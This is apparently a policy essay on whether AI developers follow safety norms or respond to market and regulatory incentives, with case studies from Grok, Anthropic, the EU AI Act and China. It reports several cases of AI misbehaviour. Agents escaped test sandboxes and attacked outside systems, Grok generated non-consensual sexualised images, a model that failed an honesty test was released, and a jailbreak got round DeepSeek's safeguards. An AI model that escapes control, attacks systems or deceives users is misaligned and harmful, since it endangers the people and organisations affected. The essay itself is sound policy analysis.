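Malaysia's communications regulator sent the companies notices on 3 and 8 January. It said their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse and did not address the risks in the tool's design. On 9 January, X restricted image generation through Grok's account on the network to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then misuse the tool there, but subscribers still could, and free users could still turn to Grok's separate app and website.

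Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. On 14 January X announced stricter limits. It said Grok's account would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that X would block the generation of such images where they were illegal. The Philippines announced its own block on 15 January.

The blocks were short, lasting about a week in the Philippines, 12 days in Malaysia and 22 days in Indonesia. The Philippines restored access after the developer promised to remove the image-editing features that worried the authorities. Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January and said that X had added safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X sent its government a letter describing measures against misuse. Indonesian officials said they would test these measures continuously and block Grok again if they found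 further violations.

X's first restriction came before any of the three blocks, so the blocks cannot have caused it, though the threat of action may have. The stricter limits came after two blocks, but by then the companies also faced investigations by the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general, as well as pressure from the EU. Britain and California probably mattered more to X's revenue than Indonesia or Malaysia did. The three South-East Asian governments may have obtained little more than written assurances about a policy that X had adopted to satisfy several authorities at once.

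X blocked certain images only where they were illegal, so the safeguard depended on local law. The external-incentives explanation predicts this when a company can easily switch a filter on in one country and off in another. If X had been following a norm against sexualised images of people who had not consented, it would have blocked them everywhere, because the harm to the person in the photograph is the same in each country. X might reply that it was following a norm of allowing all lawful speech, but that is not the norm behind the governments' demands.

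To test the new limits, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to sexualise them, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. Rival chatbots refused the same kind of request. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such images by then, but the chatbot still made them in private conversations.

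The journalists did not test Grok from South-East Asia, so their results do not show whether X kept its promises to those three governments. But the tests do show that the companies had fixed the problem only where the public could see it. A developer that complies for fear of sanctions would fix the visible part first. So might one that believed public images did the most harm, because a humiliating picture spreads further when a chatbot posts it under the victim's own photograph. The second explanation is less convincing because Grok kept making images after users had told it that the subject did not consent.

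### The export-control order on Claude

The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 threatened a larger share of a frontier developer's business. The department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a failure in the models' safeguards. It lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had introduced new safeguards and made security commitments.

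The AI Act's largest fine is about eleven days' turnover. An 18-day suspension costs a company about the same amount in sales if the customers it cuts off bring in 61% of its revenue, and about half as much if they bring in 30%. The loss would be smaller than these figures if some customers switched to an older model from the same company, and larger if some moved to a rival and stayed there. Anthropic could not know in advance that the suspension would last only 18 days.

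Either explanation could account for Anthropic's quick response, because a company that believed in safeguarding its models would also want to repair a failed safeguard. Anthropic might have made the repair without an order, though perhaps while keeping the models on sale. Equally quick repairs to weaknesses that no official knew about would be better evidence of a norm. It is also too early to treat the new safeguards as a lasting change, because the department could stop foreign sales again.

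### The Pentagon's demand for fewer restrictions

In its dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would have had to weaken its own rules to comply, so refusing could be the safer course.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic gave up most of its usual restrictions for military customers but still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to include a right to "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to agree.

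Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label designed to exclude suppliers that could sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel the company to supply Claude on his terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the threats were inconsistent, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

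Amodei refused on 26 February. He defended the restriction on surveillance on moral grounds, because he considered such surveillance incompatible with democratic values. His reason for restricting autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He argued that today's models are not reliable enough and that using them in such weapons would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not rule out these weapons permanently, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

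The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that companies doing business with the military could not also do business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that he had no legal power to impose that ban, and that the designation could apply only to work on military contracts.

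Rivals accepted the terms. xAI had reportedly done so earlier that week, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the deadline. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns and that its contract protected against both uses by referring to existing law and by providing for technical controls that OpenAI would operate itself. A few days later, after criticism from the public and some of its staff, it added more explicit wording on surveillance. OpenAI may therefore still have had a norm on these subjects, but it was willing to rely on the law and its own engineers, whereas Anthropic wanted the limits in the contract. Under an "any lawful use" clause, a change in the law also changes what the customer may do.

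Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the government had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March, 27 days after the deadline, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one designation and the president's instruction to agencies. She found that the government had probably retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's position. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the arguments quickly. The two rulings let Anthropic work with other agencies but kept it out of Pentagon contracts, and the company did not give up either of its restrictions to regain access.

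### Why Anthropic may have refused

Anthropic's refusal is the clearest case of a frontier developer's incentives conflicting with its stated norms. If norms explain the refusal, Anthropic knew what Hegseth was threatening and accepted the risk because it thought the two uses were wrong. It had already made concessions on other uses, which suggests that its managers cared more about these two. It also kept its position after the designation, when conceding might have ended the dispute.

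There is a commercial case for the same decision. The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which the company said in February 2026 was running at $14 billion a year. Even if the full $200 million had arrived in one year, it would have been about 1.4% of that. The more serious danger was that military suppliers would drop Claude too.

Refusing also brought benefits. That weekend Claude became the most downloaded free app in the US App Store. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting the two limits, which indicates that some of the people Anthropic wants to recruit cared strongly about them. Anthropic's own researchers might have resigned if it had given in. Its lawyers also had reason to expect to win in court, because the government had never publicly used this kind of designation against an American company.

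Anthropic's executives told the court in March that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. If they had expected this in February, an increase in app downloads would not easily explain the refusal. But a company seeking an urgent injunction has to show serious harm, which gives it a reason to estimate its losses high. The estimate also came after Hegseth had announced a wider ban on dealings with Anthropic than the company thought the law permitted.

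Each benefit was less certain in advance than it looks now. Managers could not know that the public would take their side, and a court can take months to restore business that customers withdraw in days. The commercial explanation must also explain why OpenAI and xAI did not seek the same publicity when they could have. Anthropic may have had more to lose from giving way because it had built its reputation on being careful. That reputation is commercially valuable, but the founders chose to build it partly because of what they believed, so commercial motives and conviction are hard to separate here.

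On balance, the refusal makes it more likely that Anthropic's managers hold a norm against these two uses. It is weaker evidence that the company would accept a similar loss to keep other safeguards, because Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions for the same customer.

### February and June compared

Four months after defying one part of the American government, Anthropic complied with another. The two demands differed in too many respects to show that incentives alone explain its choices. Someone who believes they do could say that Anthropic stood on principle while little money was at stake and gave way when its foreign customers were at risk.

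| | Pentagon, February 2026 | Commerce Department, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the demand | Remove two restrictions on use | Suspend foreigners' access after a safeguard failure |
| Legal force | Terms of a contract that Anthropic could decline | A binding order |
| Revenue directly exposed | A contract worth up to $200 million, with a threat to other government and contractor business | Foreign sales of two models |
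| Anthropic's response | Refused and went to court | Complied, then added safeguards and made security commitments |

The content of the demands alone could explain why the company refused one and accepted the other. A company that believes in limiting dangerous uses of its models would refuse to remove a restriction and agree to strengthen a safeguard, regardless of revenue.

Legal force could also explain it. Anthropic broke no law by turning down the Pentagon's terms, since a supplier may decline a contract. Ignoring an export-control order can lead to heavy fines and, for wilful violations, criminal prosecution of the people responsible. Most companies would obey such an order even if they thought it mistaken, and argue about it afterwards. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have faced a legal command in February as well, and its response would have been easier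 to compare with its response in June.

The revenue at risk could also explain the difference, because Anthropic complied in the case where the immediate loss was probably larger. With only two events and three differences between them, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered. The two explanations would predict different outcomes if a government made access to a large market depend on removing a safeguard that Anthropic considered essential.

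## Entry, delay and partial acceptance in Europe and China

Governments rarely block AI products, but developers regularly decide when to release a model in a market and which of that market's rules to accept. These decisions are frequent enough to tally, at least in Europe.

### Late and missing releases in Europe

European regulation has probably kept some AI models from Europeans, though usually through data protection law rather than the AI Act. The best figures come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

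That is about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. The report analyses 68 cases, so it seems to count a model twice if the company held it back in both places. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. They tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56, though not necessarily the only one. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready.

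Public sources are weak evidence of motive because they often consist of what the company chose to say. A developer that isn't ready to launch has some reason to blame the regulator. CEPA, a think tank, reported that many European policymakers suspected American companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent. The 56 cases are therefore better read as an upper estimate of how often regulation was the main cause. The report also was not formally peer reviewed.

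Data protection was the main legal obstacle, especially when companies trained models on personal data. Companies had more difficulty with models that handle images, audio or live video than with text models. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. It is more exposed to data-protection law than the others because it trains on Facebook and Instagram posts. In 2024 Meta said it would keep its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, out of the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable.

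Europeans seldom had to wait for the best model, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The UK never waited, and the EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic kept the Claude 3 Opus web app from consumers there. Software developers in the EU could use the same model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day. Legal questions about a consumer product are a more likely reason for the delay than worry about what the model could do, since that worry would presumably have led Anthropic to hold back the programming interface too.

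The difference between the EU and the UK is useful evidence because the UK kept much the same data-protection law after leaving the EU. GovAI attributes the higher EU rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. If that is right, companies responded more to what regulators were likely to do than to what the rules required, as the external-incentives explanation predicts. But the gap is only about 15 releases, and some of it may exist because the EU has many more languages to support.

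The companies released these models in the United States on time, without waiting to resolve European objections about personal data. This also suggests that they had not come to share those objections, which would have given them reason to delay the American release too.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delay, but this is weak evidence about the Act's future effects. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not impose fines until about five weeks after the study came out at the end of June 2026. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026).

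Delays generally became rarer over the period. From January to May 2026, the four companies delayed or withheld none of their publicly released models in the EU or the UK, although they offered a few models, such as Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that delays declined because the companies had built up their legal departments and had more reason to sell widely, and because regulators had clarified the rules. These changes all make compliance cheaper or more profitable, so they could explain the decline even if the companies' beliefs stayed the same.

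### Who signed the Code of Practice

Most frontier developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, Meta refused, and xAI accepted one of its three chapters. The chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, just before the AI Act's duties began in August 2025.

| Developer | Decision | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed the whole Code | The Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, which Anthropic said it had long supported |
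| OpenAI | Signed the whole Code | Signing reflected its commitment to providing capable and secure models to Europeans |
| Google | Signed the whole Code, with reservations | It hoped Europeans would get good AI tools, but feared that the rules would slow development and expose trade secrets |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | It said part of the Code promotes safety, but the rest harms innovation and the copyright rules go too far |
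| Meta | Refused | It said the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act |

By September 2026 these positions had not changed. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but no major Chinese developer. An April copy of the list had 28. Eight small organisations had since disappeared from it and one had joined. The eight may have withdrawn as the fines approached, or the Commission may have removed them because they don't provide general-purpose models.

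A company gains a good deal by signing the Code. The European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they followed the Code, which makes the Commission's demands more predictable and reduces paperwork. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

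Signing adds comparatively little burden, because the Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and those that refuse can't know in advance what other proof of compliance the AI Office will accept. A developer that cared only about its European revenue would therefore probably sign, as would one that believed in safety testing, so a signature hardly helps to tell them apart. Meta's refusal is equally poor evidence that it rejects safety testing, since its stated objections were legal.

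xAI's partial signature is more revealing because xAI had to choose. It had already published a draft safety framework in February 2025, so it probably gave up little by accepting the safety chapter. The copyright chapter would have committed it to a policy on training data while authors and publishers were suing AI companies over exactly that. The choice fits the external-incentives explanation well, although someone can sincerely favour safety rules and dislike copyright rules. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes xAI as calling other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Less than six months later, xAI's chatbot was producing sexualised images of real people, so its signature should not count for much as a sign of caution.

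### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission began using its powers within weeks of receiving them, but by early December 2026 it had not announced any fine or order to withdraw a model under these rules.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that is probably the date of the announcement. The Commission's statements don't confirm either date, but they make the earlier one more likely. 29 August was a Saturday, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, wrote about the AI rules on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. On 1 September the Commission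 confirmed that it had sent requests to more than thirty companies.

One set of requests, sent to developers of the most advanced models, covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The other covered copyright and the summaries of training content that the Act requires providers to publish. According to Mondaq, the second set alone went to more than 30 companies, which had published no detailed summary and had not taken part in the Commission's informal compliance dialogues. Other reports put the total for both sets at "more than 30". Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

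It is not entirely clear how binding these requests were. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a simple request about a finished AI system under the AI Office's supervision, and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. A request by formal decision is stricter. When a request concerns the models themselves, Mondaq says the Commission can fine a company for ignoring it. A cautious lawyer would advise a developer to reply in either case.

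Accidents during safety testing were the first serious test of enforcement. In July 2026 an autonomous agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then revealed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Google reported a similar incident in September, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

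OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before they told the public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They did so in the last days before fines became possible. Both also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a press report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

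The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

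When the two companies were free to choose what to give the regulator, they apparently gave it less than it thought it needed. One would expect this if they were responding to incentives, but there are also innocent explanations. They may not have known what the AI Office wanted, or they may have worried that a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help attackers.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, argue that it does not cover the testing phase. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied in The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer's loss of control affects the EU's internal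 market. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

If the Act does not cover testing, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission more in their early briefings than they had to. But Hugging Face already knew that someone had attacked it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret for long. Anthropic's disclosure may be better evidence of a norm of disclosure, if the three organisations had not already traced the intrusions to its models. Both companies also had a commercial reason to brief a regulator that would soon be able to fine them.

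### How credible the threat is

The AI Office is small, which makes its threats less credible. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and The New Indian Express later put the total at about 125. Benifei and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, said the office needs more people and expertise. Proceedings against American companies could also provoke the US government, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target them.

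The Commission has still enforced the Digital Markets Act, another EU law that Washington dislikes. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the act, and Google later changed how it displays search results. According to etailment, which reported this, the Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced AI models itself.

The Commission would still need access to the models. In May 2026, before it could compel developers to provide access, OpenAI offered it GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. Talks with Anthropic about Claude Mythos moved more slowly. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission could not say after four or five meetings whether it would get access, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity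 agency access.

Neither company faced a penalty for refusing, so fear of a fine can't explain why one was quicker than the other. OpenAI may have cared more about being open with regulators, or it may have seen a chance to look better than its rival. Anthropic had willingly let one government test the model, so general hostility to testing is an unlikely reason for its delay. It may have worried about the security of a model it considered too dangerous for general release.

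### What changed when the fines began

The Act's duties began in August 2025 and the fines a year later. Allowing for preparation time, a change in developers' conduct when the duties began would suggest that they comply because of norms, while a change only as the fines approached would suggest that they comply because of incentives.

| Conduct | Duties without fines | After fines became possible |
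|---|---|---|
| Signing the Code | Most frontier developers signed at once | No frontier developer joined or left by September |
| Publishing summaries of training content | OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none by March 2026 | More than 30 providers still had none in late August |
| Giving the Commission access to models | OpenAI offered; Anthropic negotiated | The Commission could demand it |
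| Reporting escaped agents | Both companies briefed the Commission days before fines began | Both answered formal requests in November |

The training data summaries are the most useful case because preparation time does not explain the delay. Providers must fill in a Commission template describing the data they used for training. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed five published summaries. Four met the Act's standard, including one by the Swiss AI initiative for its open model Apertus and one by the AI company Hugging Face. The fifth, Microsoft's summary for its Phi model, did not. Seven months after the duty began, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any summaries.

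If small teams could write an adequate summary, the largest companies could have too. The Act gives providers until August 2027 for models that were on sale before the duties began, but that extra time doesn't cover models these companies have released since. They most likely withheld summaries because detailed ones could help copyright holders sue them, and they lost nothing by withholding them.

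The missing summaries are fairly strong evidence that the companies had not accepted the norm of publishing them. OpenAI and Google had both signed the whole Code, but this did not commit them to publishing a summary, which follows a separate template that the Code does not replace. The summaries' absence was publicly visible, but regulators could not yet fine the companies for it.

The start of fines did not make all providers comply either, and more than 30 still had no summary three weeks later. They probably include many small companies that had never heard of the duty or thought the Commission would not bother with them. Mondaq's figure covers only companies that had stayed out of the informal dialogues, so it does not show whether OpenAI, Google and xAI had published summaries by then. If these three companies publish soon after a formal request, having done nothing for a year under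 the duty alone, that will further strengthen the case for incentives.

Developers may treat safety duties differently, because testing is less likely than publishing a data summary to lead to a lawsuit. Their record on summaries is therefore only weak evidence that they aren't committed to testing. It does show that a company can sign a code, take part in a regulator's meetings and still ignore a duty it finds expensive.

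### Companies that cite the AI Act

Far more companies use AI than develop it, and many of them now mention the AI Act in their public disclosures. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and data company, collected more than 100,000 data points on 2,973 companies worldwide. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 13% had a formal framework for governing their AI use. Of these, 53% cited the Act, and 47% of those citing it were headquartered outside the EU.

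The last figure has attracted the most attention because it suggests that the EU's rules are spreading abroad, but each percentage is a share of the previous group. Thirteen per cent of 2,973 is about 386 companies, of which roughly 205 cite the Act. About 96 of those, or 3% of the sample, are based outside the EU. American companies make up 35% of these 96, or about 34, and information technology is the largest sector.

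Hajdari's article opens with the claim that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but a company headquartered elsewhere can still be bound by it. Many of the 96 presumably cite the Act because it binds them. The Foundation itself found the effect concentrated where market incentives were strongest, and it linked the support of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI for the Code to their wish to keep selling in Europe.

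A company can also cite the Act without complying with it. Companies that cited it tended to do well on what they could put in a document, such as an AI strategy or board oversight. Only 12.4% of all companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Some of this may be symbolic compliance, though a company that has just written its first AI policy may not have put it into practice yet.

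The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* is more optimistic about the same data but distinguishes influence from impact. It also notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU technology laws by changing only their European services. The Foundation's figures can't show which companies will do that with AI. They are even less informative about frontier developers, which are a tiny part of the sample and have duties that most of the other companies don't.

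### China's assessment before release

China's requirement of permission before release took effect in August 2023 and in practice covers most public chatbots. It does not cover models that a company uses only for research or inside its own business. The developer goes through four steps:

1. It tests its training data, its filters and the model's answers against a technical standard, and writes up the results in a security assessment.
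2. It submits the assessment to the internet regulator's office in its province, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the documents and tries out the service.
4. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reviews the application and, if satisfied, adds the service to a public list.

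The technical standard is far more exact than anything in the AI Act. The version published in February 2024 listed 31 risks in five groups. The first group covered content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. The others covered discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A national standard with similar requirements replaced that version in November 2025. The table gives the main tests from the 2024 version.

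| What the developer tests | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

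The last test checks that the model answers harmless questions about Chinese history, culture and politics, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse anything remotely political. Building a filter that separates these questions from forbidden ones takes substantial work. Officials also try the service themselves, so a company can't easily pass with documents alone.

By the end of 2024 the regulator had listed 302 services, including 238 added that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has grown since. Companies that build an application on a model already on the list register through a simpler process with their provincial office. The condition has clearly left the market open to Chinese developers, who evidently find it worth meeting.

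The leading American developers have stayed out of the Chinese market. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China and in July 2024 began blocking developers there from using its models. The filing rules are only one possible reason. The US government restricts the export of AI technology to China, and an American company that trained its chatbot to enforce Chinese censorship would face outrage at home. We therefore can't tell from their absence how much the filing rules deter foreign companies.

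Companies must pass the assessment before they can offer a public chatbot, so passing it is no evidence that they believe in its requirements. Their work on dangers that the assessment does not test is more informative. The 2024 standard listed risks for developers to watch for, such as models that copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for them.

Chinese developers have made promises about these severe risks but published less work on them than the leading American developers. Zhipu, a Beijing company, joined the international commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These included publishing a safety framework by February 2025, which Zhipu had not done by then. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments to test their models and set up safety teams. The most detailed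 Chinese framework for severe risks came in July 2025 from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI, rather than from a company selling a popular chatbot.

Tests of the models suggest the same imbalance. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre belongs to a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of tests. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, also concluded that Chinese open models have weaker safeguards.

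Chinese developers therefore seem to work harder on the content that officials test than on dangers that officials don't test. This difference appears within the same companies, so company size or management can't easily explain it. It favours the external-incentives explanation and suggests that a condition gets developers to do what is measured without making them more careful in general.

Chinese developers may have tested less for severe risks because they thought their models were not yet capable enough to help anyone build a weapon. They may also test more than they publish, because a Chinese company gains little from announcing that its product could be dangerous. Both reasons for caution become less convincing as Chinese models approach American ones in ability. If Beijing added tests for severe risks to the filing procedure and developers' testing suddenly improved, this would show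 that they had been able to do such testing but had lacked a reason to.

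## Conduct where market access does not depend on safety

Developers have also made safety promises that no authority can enforce, and some American safety laws carry at most a modest fine. A company that breaks such a promise or law can keep selling. If developers keep these promises and obey these laws about as reliably as they meet market-access conditions, the threat of losing a market probably has little effect on their behavior.

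### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Each made the same eight commitments, which included testing models adversarially, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what models can and can't do. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and the government set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

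Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed about three quarters of the time, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

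The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company has to describe a product to sell it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. Eight companies showed no sign of rewarding outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 of them scoring zero. The study's abstract gives the average score for this commitment as 17%, while its main text gives 22.9%. The individual company scores in the study fit the lower figure.

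The companies did best where a promise also helped them sell, but this pattern supports the external-incentives explanation less than it appears to. The low score for weight security probably reflects secrecy more than carelessness. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to describe how. A developer would also protect such valuable property without any promise.

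Scores based on public documents can also be too high. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behavior either. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, had the six highest scores. They are also among the largest companies in the group, with the most money for safety teams and the most to lose from a scandal.

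### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to follow them, and four more joined later. By late 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, three of them before the summit. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI met the deadline only with a draft that was mostly placeholders, and published a fuller version in August 2025. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that is a party to these disputes because it has accused several developers of breaking their own rules.

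Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so ignorance of how to write a better framework can't explain most of the gap between that score and the actual ones.

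No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and seven of the 12 gave internal auditors no role.

These grades measure companies' written commitments, and a developer might do far more than its framework requires, or less. Vague commitments are still informative, because a company that wants to keep its options open will avoid a rule that outsiders can catch it breaking.

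xAI did write one precise rule. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. It later released another model that scored 49%. Nobody could penalise the company for the first release, and the rule evidently did not stop it.

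### After the US revoked its reporting order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of very large models to report their training plans, security measures and adversarial test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, a rare case of a government removing an incentive for safety.

Much of the testing seems to have continued. Wang and colleagues point out that Trump's revocation did not undo the White House commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed agreements in 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, direct access to their models. The government renamed the institute in 2025 but kept it. In September 2025, eight months after the revocation, OpenAI was still fixing weaknesses that the institute's testers found.

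Public reporting continued too, but less regularly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its report on a model's tests and risks, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. These lapses may be unrelated to the revoked order, which required developers to report to the government, not to the public.

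It is harder to establish whether companies still send the government the reports that the order required, because those reports were confidential. The study of the White House commitments includes only evidence collected up to three weeks before the revocation, so it can't show whether reporting continued. The incentive to report was already weak before the revocation, because the Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reports in 2024 but had not finalized the rule when Trump took office.

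Developers may have continued most of their testing because they expected new rules. They had known since August 2024 that the EU's duties would apply within a year, and California passed its own law in September 2025. A company that dismissed its testers in January 2025 would soon have had to rehire them.

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the American testers even though neither the EU nor California required it. They may have thought it right to let a government body examine their models. But the same government was about to become a large customer, and its testers offered expertise on weapons and cyberattacks that companies find hard to hire. Because cooperation required little of the companies and brought them these benefits, it is only slight evidence of a norm.

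### California's law and its modest fines

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review, but can't use SB 53 to take a model off the market.

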